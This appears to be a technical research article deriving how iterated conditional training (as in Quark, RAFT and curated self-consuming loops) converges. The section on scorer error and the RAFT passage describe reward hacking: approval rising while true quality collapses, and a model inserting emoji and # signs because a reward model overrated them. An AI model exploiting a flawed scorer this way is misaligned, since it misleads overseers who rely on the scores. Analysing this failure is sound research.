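# Iterated conditional training on a language model's own relabelled samples, and the distributions it converges to

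## The training loop, step by step

Iterated conditional training fine-tunes a language model on its own outputs. The model generates a batch of outputs, and an external scorer rates each one. The trainer adds each rating to the model's input as a special token beside the prompt. Supervised training then makes each output more probable given its prompt and token. The trainer then repeats the procedure, using the token for the best rating to sample the next batch.

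The original model, $p_0$, is the language model before the loop starts. The scorer may be a function, another model or a person. We call the special token the quality token, $c$, and the best quality token is $c^+$. A round is one pass of sampling, scoring, relabelling and retraining. The data pool in round $t$ consists of the samples used for retraining, and the pool distribution, $\mu_t$, gives the share of each output in that pool.

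Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used such a loop in *Quark* to steer GPT-2 away from toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition. Their algorithm is the running example because they specified each step in detail.

### What a model learns from a quality token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

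$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the output tokens before position $i$. In an example from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a well-trained model prompted for the capital of Australia gives Canberra more probability than Melbourne or Sydney, but still gives the wrong cities some. To generate text, the software draws a token from the next-token distribution, appends it and repeats. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs for each prompt. Maximum-likelihood training, the standard method, adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of the examples in a dataset.

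A quality token is an extra entry in the vocabulary, and the model learns its meaning only by training on triples of prompt, token and output. When researchers add such tokens to an already trained model, they have to choose starting values for the vectors that represent them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes setting these vectors to the average of all the other token vectors plus a little random noise.

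An example with two outputs shows what the label $c^+$ comes to mean. Suppose that a prompt allows only A and B, and that the original model writes A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75. The scorer is somewhat erratic and gives $c^+$, the best label, to A 90% of the time and to B 30% of the time, so the label likelihoods are $L(A) = 0.9$ and $L(B) = 0.3$. Out of 1,000 samples, about 250 are As and 750 are Bs, and about 225 of each get the best label. So about 450 training examples carry $c^+$, and half of them are As. A model that reproduces these examples faithfully will write A half the time when $c^+$ is in its input, up from a quarter of the time for the original model.

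To see why maximum likelihood leads there, one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $r$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{r(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $q$ can produce an output that $r$ gives zero probability. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value. In the example, the divergence of the new 50–50 distribution from the original model is 0.144 nats, while the divergence of the original model from the new distribution is 0.131 nats.

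Now take all the training examples that share a prompt and a token $c$. Write $P(y \mid c)$ for the share of each output among them and $q(y \mid c)$ for the probability that the model assigns to it. The average log-likelihood is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid c) \ln q(y \mid c) = -H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q)$$

where $H(P)$, the entropy of the examples, does not depend on the model. Raising the likelihood therefore means shrinking the divergence, and the best possible model is $q = P$. By Bayes' rule, the distribution that the model learns for the best token after one round is

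$$p(y \mid x, c^+) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, L(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y' \mid x)\, L(y')}$$

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, derive the same optimum for a model that receives written feedback instead of Quark's token. The formula reweights the outputs by multiplying each one's old probability by its chance of earning the best label, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The prior is the distribution that a token reweights in a given round, which is $p_0$ in the first round and the pool distribution afterwards.

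All this assumes that retraining reproduces the conditional distribution of the pool perfectly, from unlimited data. Most of the derivations about the loop's long-run behaviour depend on this exact-fit assumption. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, similarly first define their learner as a table of counts, much like the 225 out of 450 above, then replace the table with a neural network. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, restrict their convergence analysis to finite environments and leave aside both function approximation and limited samples. Srivastava and colleagues replaced the table partly because a network can generalise to commands that no stored example matches, and they rely on this to find better behaviour. Under exact fit, no such generalisation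 happens, and an output with probability zero stays at zero.

A fixed point is a distribution that another round leaves unchanged. The 50–50 distribution is not a fixed point. If it supplies the next pool, the same scorer yields 0.45 parts of A to 0.15 parts of B, and A's share rises to 0.75. A pool of only As is a fixed point. So is a pool of only Bs, even though the scorer favours A, because relabelling cannot raise the share of an output that the pool lacks.

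### Quark from the first pool to the test

In the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues start with the large version of GPT-2 and 85,000 training prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations. The original model writes a continuation for each prompt, with no quality token in its input. Perspective, a Google service that rates comments, then scores each continuation, here on a scale from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic). The scored continuations make up the first pool.

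To label the samples, Quark sorts the whole pool by score and divides it into $K$ equal parts, or quantiles, each with its own token from $r_1$ (worst) to $r_K$ (best). For toxicity, $K$ is 5, so with one continuation per prompt, each part would hold 17,000 samples. The token $r_5$ corresponds to $c^+$. Because Quark ranks samples from all prompts together, a fairly mild continuation of an inflammatory opening is ranked against continuations of harmless ones. A label therefore reflects the prompt to some extent, as well as the quality of the continuation.

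Training then maximises the following objective over the weights $\theta$ of a copy of the original model:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_k|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_k} \Big[ \ln p_\theta(y \mid r_k, x) - \beta \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r_k, x, y_{<i})\big) \Big]$$

The objective averages over the $K$ quantiles and, within each quantile $\mathcal{D}_k$, over its $|\mathcal{D}_k|$ prompt-output pairs. Since the quantiles are equal in size, every sample in the pool has the same weight, but good and bad samples train the model's behaviour under different tokens. The term $\ln p_\theta(y \mid r_k, x)$ is the conditional log-likelihood from the previous section.

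The remaining term is a penalty that holds the model near $p_0$. At every position $i$ of the output, it measures the divergence between the original model's next-token distribution, computed without the quality token, and that of the model in training, computed with it. The original model is the first argument of the divergence, so the penalty is heaviest where $p_0$ gives a token appreciable probability and the new model gives it almost none. The weight $\beta$ scales the penalty. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.05 by default and to 0.01 in their experiment on repetition.

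After a stretch of training, the model generates again with $r_K$ in front of every prompt. Quark scores the new outputs, adds them to the pool, and re-sorts the whole pool. The requested token is the one in the input when the model samples, and the achieved label is the token the output later receives based on its score. The two can differ. If the model produces an insult when given $r_5$, the insult goes back into training under a low token, so the loop can correct a token whose outputs score lower than the token indicates. At test time, the trainer again puts $r_K in the input and evaluates the outputs.

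Under the published settings, training is also far from an exact fit. The toxicity run takes 8,000 gradient steps with 128 examples each and explores 16 times, or once every 500 steps, so the model trains on 64,000 examples between explorations. The first pool alone holds 85,000 samples, and the pool grows by the same number each time if every exploration covers all the prompts, as the algorithm is written. A typical round therefore ends before the model has seen the whole pool once.

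### Where the idea came from

The token comes from Keskar and colleagues, who trained CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, on text that began with a control code naming its source or type. They took the codes from structure already in the data, such as web addresses, and trained the model only once. Users could then ask for a horror story or a product review with a given star rating by giving the matching code.

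The loop came from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the agent rewards as commands, such as "obtain this much reward within this much time", instead of predicting them. Whatever the agent does, its actions fulfil the command to obtain the reward it actually collected, so every episode becomes a correct training example in hindsight. Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm. It fills a buffer with random episodes, trains a network to map commands to actions, issues commands modelled on the best episodes in the buffer, stores the results, and repeats from the training step.

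*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. They trained the model on recorded sequences of states, actions and remaining rewards, then requested a high reward at test time. In one example, they trained it only on random walks through a graph, and it produced shortest paths when they requested the highest return. The dataset stayed fixed, and Štrupl and colleagues describe the method as essentially one iteration of upside-down reinforcement learning. Quark combines Decision Transformer's reward conditioning with control codes, repeated exploration and a KL penalty taken from earlier work on reinforcement learning for language models.

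Conditioning on quality can improve a model's samples considerably even without a loop. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, marked each sentence of a training corpus with a good or bad token and trained a small model on it from scratch. Samples conditioned on the good token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for samples from a model trained the ordinary way.

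The approach is still in use. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot-control model that takes a binary indicator of whether an action was better than expected. Luo and colleagues condition each round on whole sentences of feedback, and the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places their method among those that preserve the most of a critique's content.

### The choices that differ between versions

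Loops that look alike on paper can differ in five respects, and the mathematics is sensitive to all of them.

Labels may be fixed or relative. Korbak and colleagues use fixed labels, calling a sentence good if its score passes a constant threshold. Quark's labels are relative because they give a sample's quantile within the current pool, so the same continuation can have the best token in one round and a middling one later, after better samples have arrived. The pool may be fresh, holding only the latest batch, or growing, keeping every earlier batch as well. In a growing pool, the original model's samples become a smaller share but never disappear.

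The trainer must also decide which token to request. Quark always requests the best token. Srivastava and colleagues request somewhat more than the agent has usually achieved, drawing the desired return from a range between the average return of the best stored episodes and one standard deviation above it. The penalty may or may not keep the model close to $p_0$.

| Loop | Labels | Pool | Requested token | Penalty toward $p_0$ |
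|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Quantiles of the current pool | Growing | Best quantile | Yes, $\beta$ = 0.05 or 0.01 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Fixed: reward obtained and time taken | A set number of the best episodes so far | At or above the average of the best episodes | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Fixed: written feedback from one source | Fresh | Positive feedback | None in the objective |

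The last choice is whether each round continues from the current weights or restarts from the original ones. All three loops continue from the current weights. Under the exact-fit assumption, the choice makes no difference, because a perfect fit depends only on the pool and the penalty, if there is one. With 500 gradient steps per round, it can matter a lot, because continuing carries over the effects of earlier rounds.

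We need to know whether the loop settles at a fixed point, which one, and after how many rounds. We also need to know what happens to the prior along the way. The first round reweights $p_0$ and keeps its proportions among equally rated outputs, but later rounds reweight a pool that earlier requests have already skewed, so the model could lose much of its original fluency and variety.

This loop differs from on-policy reinforcement learning in how it uses the reward. In on-policy methods, the current model samples responses and a gradient step raises their expected reward. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form, in which an advantage function measures how good each response is relative to others. Quark's loss contains no reward value. The scorer's number determines which token a sample gets, and the rest of the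 training is ordinary imitation. Lu and colleagues still class Quark as reinforcement learning, but off-policy, meaning that it also learns from samples that earlier versions of the model wrote. They report less toxic text than with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard on-policy method.

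## Repeated rounds with fixed labels, and where they settle

In the simplest version of the loop, the labels are fixed, each round uses a fresh pool, there is no penalty toward $p_0$, and the trainer always requests $c^+$. Under the exact-fit assumption, we can work out its whole course by hand. The derivations below treat a single prompt and omit it from the notation, because with fixed labels and an exact fit the outputs for one prompt don't affect those for another.

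### One round as reward maximisation

The Bayes formula for the first round holds in every later round too, with the pool distribution $\mu_t$ in the place of $p_0$:

$$p_t(y \mid c^+) = \frac{\mu_t(y)\, L(y)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y'} \mu_t(y')\, L(y')$$

Here $Z_t$ is the share of the pool that earned the best label. For any other token $c$, $L(y)$ becomes the probability that the scorer gives $y$ the label $c$.

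Samples with worse labels do not enter the formula for $c^+$. A trainer who only requests $c^+$ would therefore get the same distribution by fine-tuning only on the samples with the best label. Experiments are needed to determine whether also training on the other samples helps a real network, which shares its weights across tokens.

The same distribution also solves a reinforcement learning problem. Let $\pi$ be any distribution over outputs, and consider

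$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln L(y) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu_t)$$

The reward is the log of the chance of earning the best label, and the penalty for moving away from the pool has weight 1. Writing out the divergence and collecting the logarithms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu_t(y) L(y)} = \ln Z_t - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p_t(\cdot \mid c^+)\big)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ equals the retrained model. Luo and colleagues state this result for samples from the original model, where $\mu_t$ is $p_0$. They also explain that a trainer would not usually maximise $J$ directly, because one can sample the scorer's labels but cannot compute $\ln L(y)$. Maximum likelihood requires only samples, and it minimises the divergence with its two arguments swapped. Both divergences have the same minimum if the model can represent the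 target distribution, but otherwise the two methods can lead to different models.

### What t rounds do

With a fresh pool, the outputs that the model writes under $c^+$ after one round are the whole pool for the next. Write $p_t(y)$ for the model's distribution under $c^+$ after round $t$. Each round multiplies the previous distribution by $L$ and rescales it, so

$$p_t(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, L(y)^t}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\, L(y')^t}$$

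The rescaling cancels when we compare two outputs $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln \frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)} = \ln \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + t \ln \frac{L(a)}{L(b)}$$

The log-odds change by the same amount in every round, and that amount depends only on the ratio of the label likelihoods. A scorer who gives $c^+$ half as often to every output therefore produces the same sequence of distributions, though the trainer would have to sample twice as much to collect the same number of $c^+$ examples.

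Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty usually measures the distance from the original model. The maximiser of $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0)$ is proportional to $p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, by the same algebra as above. With the reward $r = \ln L$, this becomes $p_0(y)\, L(y)^{1/\alpha}$, which is the loop's distribution after $t$ rounds if

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{t}$$

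Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, noted the same correspondence for a related loop in which people pick their favourite samples. Each round penalises the model at full weight for departing from the latest pool, but that pool has already moved away from $p_0$, so the effective penalty for leaving $p_0$ falls to a half in round 2, a third in round 3, and so on. A reinforcement learning run with penalty weight $\alpha = 0.1$ has a fixed target, which the loop reaches in round 10 and then moves past.

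To find the limit, let $L^*$ be the highest label likelihood among the outputs that $p_0$ can produce, and divide the top and bottom of the formula for $p_t$ by $(L^*)^t$. Every term with a lower $L$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

$$p_\infty(y) = \frac{p_0(y)}{\sum_{y':\, L(y') = L^*} p_0(y')} \quad \text{if } L(y) = L^*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The top-rated outputs keep their relative proportions from the original model, and all other outputs disappear. The second-best level disappears most slowly. If its label likelihood is $L_2$ and the best level's is $L^*$, each round multiplies its odds relative to the best level by $L_2 / L^*$, so it takes many rounds to disappear when the two likelihoods are close.

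Deterministic labels are an exception to this slow convergence. If the scorer always gives an output the same label, $L(y)$ is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. One round therefore reaches the fixed point, which is $p_0$ restricted to the accepted outputs. Luo and colleagues observe that this distribution also maximises expected reward when correct responses receive 1, incorrect ones receive 0, and there is no KL penalty. Every other distribution over correct responses does too. Among them, the fixed point has the smallest KL divergence from $p_0$, equal to $-\ln$ of the share of $p_0$'s samples that the scorer accepts.

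A constant threshold on a deterministic score, such as the one Korbak and colleagues used to mark sentences as good, produces fixed labels. An output just above the threshold gets the same token as one far above it, and no number of rounds will separate them. In practice, later rounds may still improve the model, but mainly because earlier rounds did not fit their pools exactly.

### A worked example

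Suppose the original model can write three outputs. U is common and poor, V is uncommon and decent, and W is rare and rated highest by the scorer. Their original probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their label likelihoods are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. In round 1, multiplying each probability by its label likelihood gives 0.090, 0.054 and 0.009, which add up to 0.153. Dividing each product by this total gives the second row below. The approval column shows the share of the model's samples that would earn the best label, and the last column shows the divergence of the current model from $p_0$.

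| Rounds completed | U | V | W | Approval | $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_0)$, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.153 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.353 | 0.059 | 0.324 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.655 | 0.164 | 0.558 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.704 | 0.264 | 0.663 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.542 | 0.457 | 0.737 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 3.91 |
| 17 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.897 | 4.53 |

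The poor output disappears quickly, because V's odds against it grow sixfold in every round and W's grow ninefold. W gains on V much more slowly. It starts at one ninth of V's share and gains by a factor of 1.5 per round, so it overtakes V in round 6 and needs 17 rounds to reach 99%. V's share eventually falls toward zero, but it first rises to 70% in round 3, and a trainer who stopped there would have a model that mostly writes the second-best output.

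Approval can never exceed 0.9, because even W gets the best label only nine times in ten. The divergence cannot exceed $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ nats. For whole texts this upper bound can be very high, because a language model may give any particular text a tiny probability.

Assuming an exact fit obscures the risk of losing rare outputs. A pool of 100 samples from this model has a 40% chance of containing no copy of W with the best label. A learner that tabulates its pool would then give W zero probability under $c^+$, and the loop would end at V.

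*Spend Wisely* (2025) studies how many samples to use in each round in an idealised case with a Gaussian generator and an exponential reward function. In this case, errors from early rounds matter exponentially less by the end, so the most efficient way to use a fixed budget is to increase the number of samples exponentially over the rounds rather than keep it constant.

### Proofs for models trained on curated samples

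Ferbach and colleagues studied a loop without quality tokens. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user several images for a prompt. The user enlarges a favourite, and the enlarged images find their way into later training sets. In their model of this process, the generator draws $K$ samples independently from $p_t$, and the user picks sample $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

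where $r$ is a fixed reward function that describes the user's taste. The next generator fits the distribution of the picks exactly. It follows that $p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, H^K_{p_t}(x)$. The multiplier is $K$ times the average chance that the user picks $x$ from a group whose other members, $z_2, \dots, z_K$, are random samples from $p_t$:

$$H^K_{p_t}(x) = K\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=2}^{K} e^{r(z_k) - r(x)}}\right]$$

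The multiplier is always below $K$, so an output's probability grows less than $K$-fold in one round. As $K$ increases, the multiplier approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average over $p_t$. This limit is the Bayes update from the start of this section, with $e^r$ in place of $L$. A scorer who labels each sample separately produces the same update without large groups, because no label depends on the other samples.

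Small groups slow the loop. In the three-output example with $K = 2$ and $e^r = L$, the formula for $H^K$ gives W a share of 28% after 10 rounds, compared with 86.5% in the table. W takes about 37 rounds to reach 99%.

The central result about progress is their Lemma 2.2. If $r_*$ is the highest reward within reach of $p_0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

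The proof compares the user's pick with a random sample from the same group. The pick's expected $e^r$ is higher by the sum of $(e^{r(x_i)} - e^{r(x_j)})^2$ over all pairs in the group, divided by $K$ times the group's total $e^r$. That total is at most $K e^{r_*}$, and the expected squared difference in $e^r$ between two independent samples is twice the variance of $e^r$. Summing over the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs gives the bound.

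With separate labels, one line of algebra replaces the bound with an equality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[L] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L]} = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[L]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L]}$$

In the example, the first round adds 0.171 to an approval of 0.153, but the large-$K$ form of the lemma guarantees a gain of only 0.029. The lemma's bound is therefore too loose to estimate speed, but it is useful for proving convergence. Expected $e^r$ cannot rise above $e^{r_*}$, so the gains have a finite sum and the variances must shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues also show that the share of outputs close to the top reward never falls, which rules out convergence to a lower reward.

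Ferbach and colleagues prove that a distribution is a fixed point of the loop if and only if all its outputs have the same reward. With quality tokens, a fixed point must satisfy $p(y) = p(y) L(y) / Z$, so $L(y) = Z$ for every output that the model can write. A pool of only Vs is therefore a fixed point, but an unstable one. If one sample in a million were a W, the Ws would outnumber the Vs after 35 rounds.

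Their Theorem 2.1 shows that the limit is $p_*$, the original distribution restricted to outputs with reward $r_*$ and rescaled, and that $\mathrm{KL}(p_* \,\|\, p_t)$ goes to zero. The probabilities of outputs with equal rewards always change by the same factor, so this divergence is $-\ln$ of the total probability that $p_t$ gives to outputs with the best reward. In the example it is 0.009 nats after 17 rounds. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_*)$, is infinite in every round because $p_t$ always keeps some probability on worse outputs.

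The theorem requires that $p_0$ give positive probability to the best level. For images, which vary continuously, the highest reward may belong to a single point with probability zero. The expected $e^r$ still rises to its maximum, but the distribution keeps narrowing around that point and never converges in the theorem's sense. A language model with a limit on output length can produce only finitely many texts, and it gives each of them positive probability unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens, so the condition formally holds.

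The limit describes a practical run only if the best outputs are common enough to be sampled early on. Suppose that $p_0$ gives a string of gibberish a probability of $10^{-30}$ and that the gibberish earns the best label 99% of the time, while ordinary good answers make up half of $p_0$ and earn it 90% of the time. According to the formula, the limit is gibberish, but the gibberish would take 718 rounds to become more likely than the good answers. With any realistic number of samples, it would never appear in a pool.

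Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the collapse with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 through simulated $K$-way choices, with a reward proportional to an image classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds, the generator converged on aeroplanes. The experiment shows that the predicted collapse can occur with real networks and finite data, although this reward is unusually clear-cut.

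Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add an explicit rate for finite $K$. In their version, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a parameter $\tau$ sets how sharply users distinguish between them. If one output's reward exceeds another's by at least $\Delta$, the worse output's odds shrink in every round by at least the factor

$$\lambda_K(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{(1 - e^{-\tau \Delta})(K - 1)}{e^{2\tau} + K - 1}$$

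For $\tau = 1$ and the gap between V and W ($\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41), this factor is 0.96 with two candidates. As $K$ grows, it falls toward the ratio $L(V)/L(W)$ in the example, which is about 0.67.

### Raters who disagree, and tastes that drift

Real raters disagree with one another, and the same rater may score differently from day to day. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, model this by adding a random term to each rater's reward. In the limit of large $K$, only the average of $e^r$ for each output matters, where $r$ includes the random term. This average replaces $L$, and the loop converges to the outputs that maximise it. They also prove that the gain per round is at least the variance divided by the mean, which matches the equality above. They note that the results also hold for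 models that take a prompt.

If raters fall into two camps, averaging over them can eliminate the output that the smaller camp prefers. Suppose the first camp gives X the best label 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, and the second camp does the reverse. If raters from the first camp judge 60% of the samples, the averaged likelihood of the best label is 0.58 for X and 0.42 for Y, and the loop converges to producing only X.

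Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reach a different outcome by changing one detail. In each selection, one of two reward functions governs the choice, the first with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1 - q$. For large $K$, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \left( q\, \frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1 - q)\, \frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]} \right)$$

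Each reward has its own denominator, so each camp supplies a fixed share of the next training set, even if it likes few of the model's current outputs. When one camp's favourites become rare, its denominator shrinks and the remaining favourites receive a larger boost. Falahati and colleagues prove that both high-reward regions keep a share bounded away from zero, assuming that the regions do not overlap, that outputs outside them lose probability in every round, and that neither reward favours the other's region too much.

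A trainer could reproduce this update with quality tokens by giving each camp its own best token, then requesting the first camp's token for a share $q$ of the samples and the second camp's for the rest. With the numbers above and $q = 0.6$, the update settles at 62.5% X and 37.5% Y. With a single shared token, the model collapses onto X. Pooling all approval under one label causes this collapse, even when raters disagree.

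Fixed labels also exclude changes in users' preferences. Wei and colleagues consider users whose preferences move toward the average features of whatever the model currently produces. Training can then settle on any single output. An output takes over at a geometric rate if its starting share is large enough and users' initial preferences are close enough to its features. W wins from any positive starting share under a fixed scorer, but when preferences drift, the common output may win because users have grown used to it. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, found that even with fixed preferences, more curation can lower a model's long-run alignment when several models train on one another's outputs.

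### When the scorer is wrong

Everything so far concerns approval. The limit maximises the scorer's probability of giving the best label, whatever the merits of the output. To see how the two can come apart, let $g(y)$ be an output's true quality. The Bayes update changes its average in one round to

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[g L]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L]} = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[g] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(g, L)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L]}$$

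Quality rises as long as it correlates positively with approval among the model's current outputs. That correlation can change sign as the loop proceeds, even though the scorer stays the same.

Suppose that in the three-output example, W is worthless text that the scorer mistakenly rates highly, and that true quality is 0.2 for U, 1 for V and 0 for W. Average quality starts at 0.27 and climbs to 0.71 in round 3, while the loop is mostly replacing U with V. After that, the loop replaces V with W. Quality falls below its starting value in round 8 and is down to 0.01 after round 17. Approval rises throughout, from 0.15 to 0.90, so the trainer's measurements don't reveal the decline.

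Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that covariance plays a similar role when some raters are malicious, for example because a company pays them to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If the malicious reward is positively correlated with the genuine one, the expected genuine reward still rises in every round. If the correlation is negative, the expected genuine reward isn't guaranteed to rise, and may oscillate or move away from its maximum.

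This can happen without malicious scoring. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the ten classes grew steadily more uneven. In Luo and colleagues' work with written feedback, responses got shorter over the rounds when the requested feedback praised concision.

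A scoring error, however small, can also change the limit completely if the best outputs are nearly tied. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a loop without any reference data, an error of size $\eta$ in the reward can move all the probability to different outputs if some outputs lie within $\eta$ of the best. If V's true label likelihood were 0.89 and W's 0.90, an error of just over 1% would be enough to make the loop converge to V instead of W.

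This instability matters less in a short run, as the formula for $p_t$ shows. If the scorer's $\ln L$ is off by at most $\eta$ for every output, the odds between any two outputs after $t$ rounds are off by at most a factor of $e^{2\eta t}$. With $\eta = 0.05$, that factor is 1.65 after 5 rounds and 148 after 50. In this version of the loop, only the number of rounds limits the effect of the scorer's mistakes, as the penalty weight does in reinforcement learning. Choosing when to stop therefore requires a measure of quality other than the scorer's labels, such as ratings from a separate panel of human judges. Zhao and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, mixing reference data into every round makes the limit stable as well.

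## Quantile labels and a growing data pool

With a fixed threshold and a deterministic scorer, the loop stops after one round. Quark's quantile labels keep it going, because the best label always goes to the top $1/K$ of the pool, however good the pool becomes.

The derivations below again assume a single prompt, an exact fit, no penalty toward $p_0$, and a trainer who always requests $c^+$. At first they also assume continuous scores, so no two outputs tie.

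### A bar that rises every round

Let $u(y)$ be the probability that a sample from $p_0$ scores higher than $y$. The median output has $u = 1/2$, and better outputs have smaller $u$. For samples from $p_0$, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Ranking by score is the same as ranking by $u$, so only the order of the scores matters.

With a fresh pool, round 1 ranks samples from $p_0$, and those with $u < 1/K$ get the best label. Under $c^+$, the retrained model writes this slice of $p_0$ in its original proportions. The slice is then the whole pool for round 2, and its own top $1/K$ is the part with $u < 1/K^2$. After $t$ rounds,

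$$p_t(y) = K^t\, p_0(y) \ \text{ if } u(y) < K^{-t}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_0) = t \ln K$$

Every round adds the same divergence, 1.61 nats for $K = 5$, whatever the scorer measures. The gain in score depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed under $p_0$, the cutoff for the best label is 0.8 standard deviations above the original mean in round 1, 3.4 in round 5 and 5.2 in round 10. The second five rounds raise the cutoff only about half as far as the first five, for the same added divergence.

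Optimisation researchers used this procedure long before Quark. In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) study methods that sample from a distribution, rank the samples and shift the distribution toward the best ones. One of these, the cross-entropy method, fits the next distribution to the best samples by minimising a KL divergence, as maximum likelihood does with the $c^+$ examples. They point out that good points stop ranking well right after the distribution shifts, because the whole distribution has improved. With fixed labels, the approval rate could measure progress, but in the quantile loop the share of $c^+$ labels can't, because exactly $1/K$ of every pool earns the best label.

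*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) ranks responses without using label tokens. In each round, the current model writes $K$ responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model is fine-tuned on those picks. The best of $K$ samples has a $u$ above some value only if all $K$ samples do, so each round raises that probability to the power $K$. If every fit is exact, $t$ rounds are equivalent to picking the best of $K^t$ samples from $p_0$. The divergence from $p_0$ is then $t \ln K - 1 + K^{-t}$, which is less than one nat below the divergence for quantile labels.

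An early version of Dong and colleagues' experiment shows the danger of a reward threshold that keeps rising. The reward model gave mistakenly high scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began inserting both at random. Dong and colleagues noticed because the selected samples became less diverse, and they cleaned or deleted the affected ones. A fixed threshold might have accepted emoji too, but it wouldn't have ranked responses with emoji above other acceptable ones.

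### Keeping the earlier batches

Quark never discards a sample, and this slows the loop considerably. Suppose that all batches are equal in size, and let $1/a_t$ be the fraction of $p_0$ that the model covers after round $t$, so that $a_0 = 1$. The batch that the model writes after round $i$ is uniform over $u < 1/a_i$, with density $a_i$. Where all the batches overlap, the density of the pool is therefore the average of the $a_i$. The top $1/K$ of the pool ends where $u$ times this average equals $1/K$, so

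$$a_{t+1} = K \cdot \frac{a_0 + a_1 + \dots + a_t}{t+1}$$

The next inverse fraction is $K$ times the average of the earlier ones. Multiplying by $t+1$ and subtracting the same equation for the previous round leaves

$$a_{t+1} = a_t\, \frac{t+K}{t+1}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad a_t = \binom{t+K-1}{t}$$

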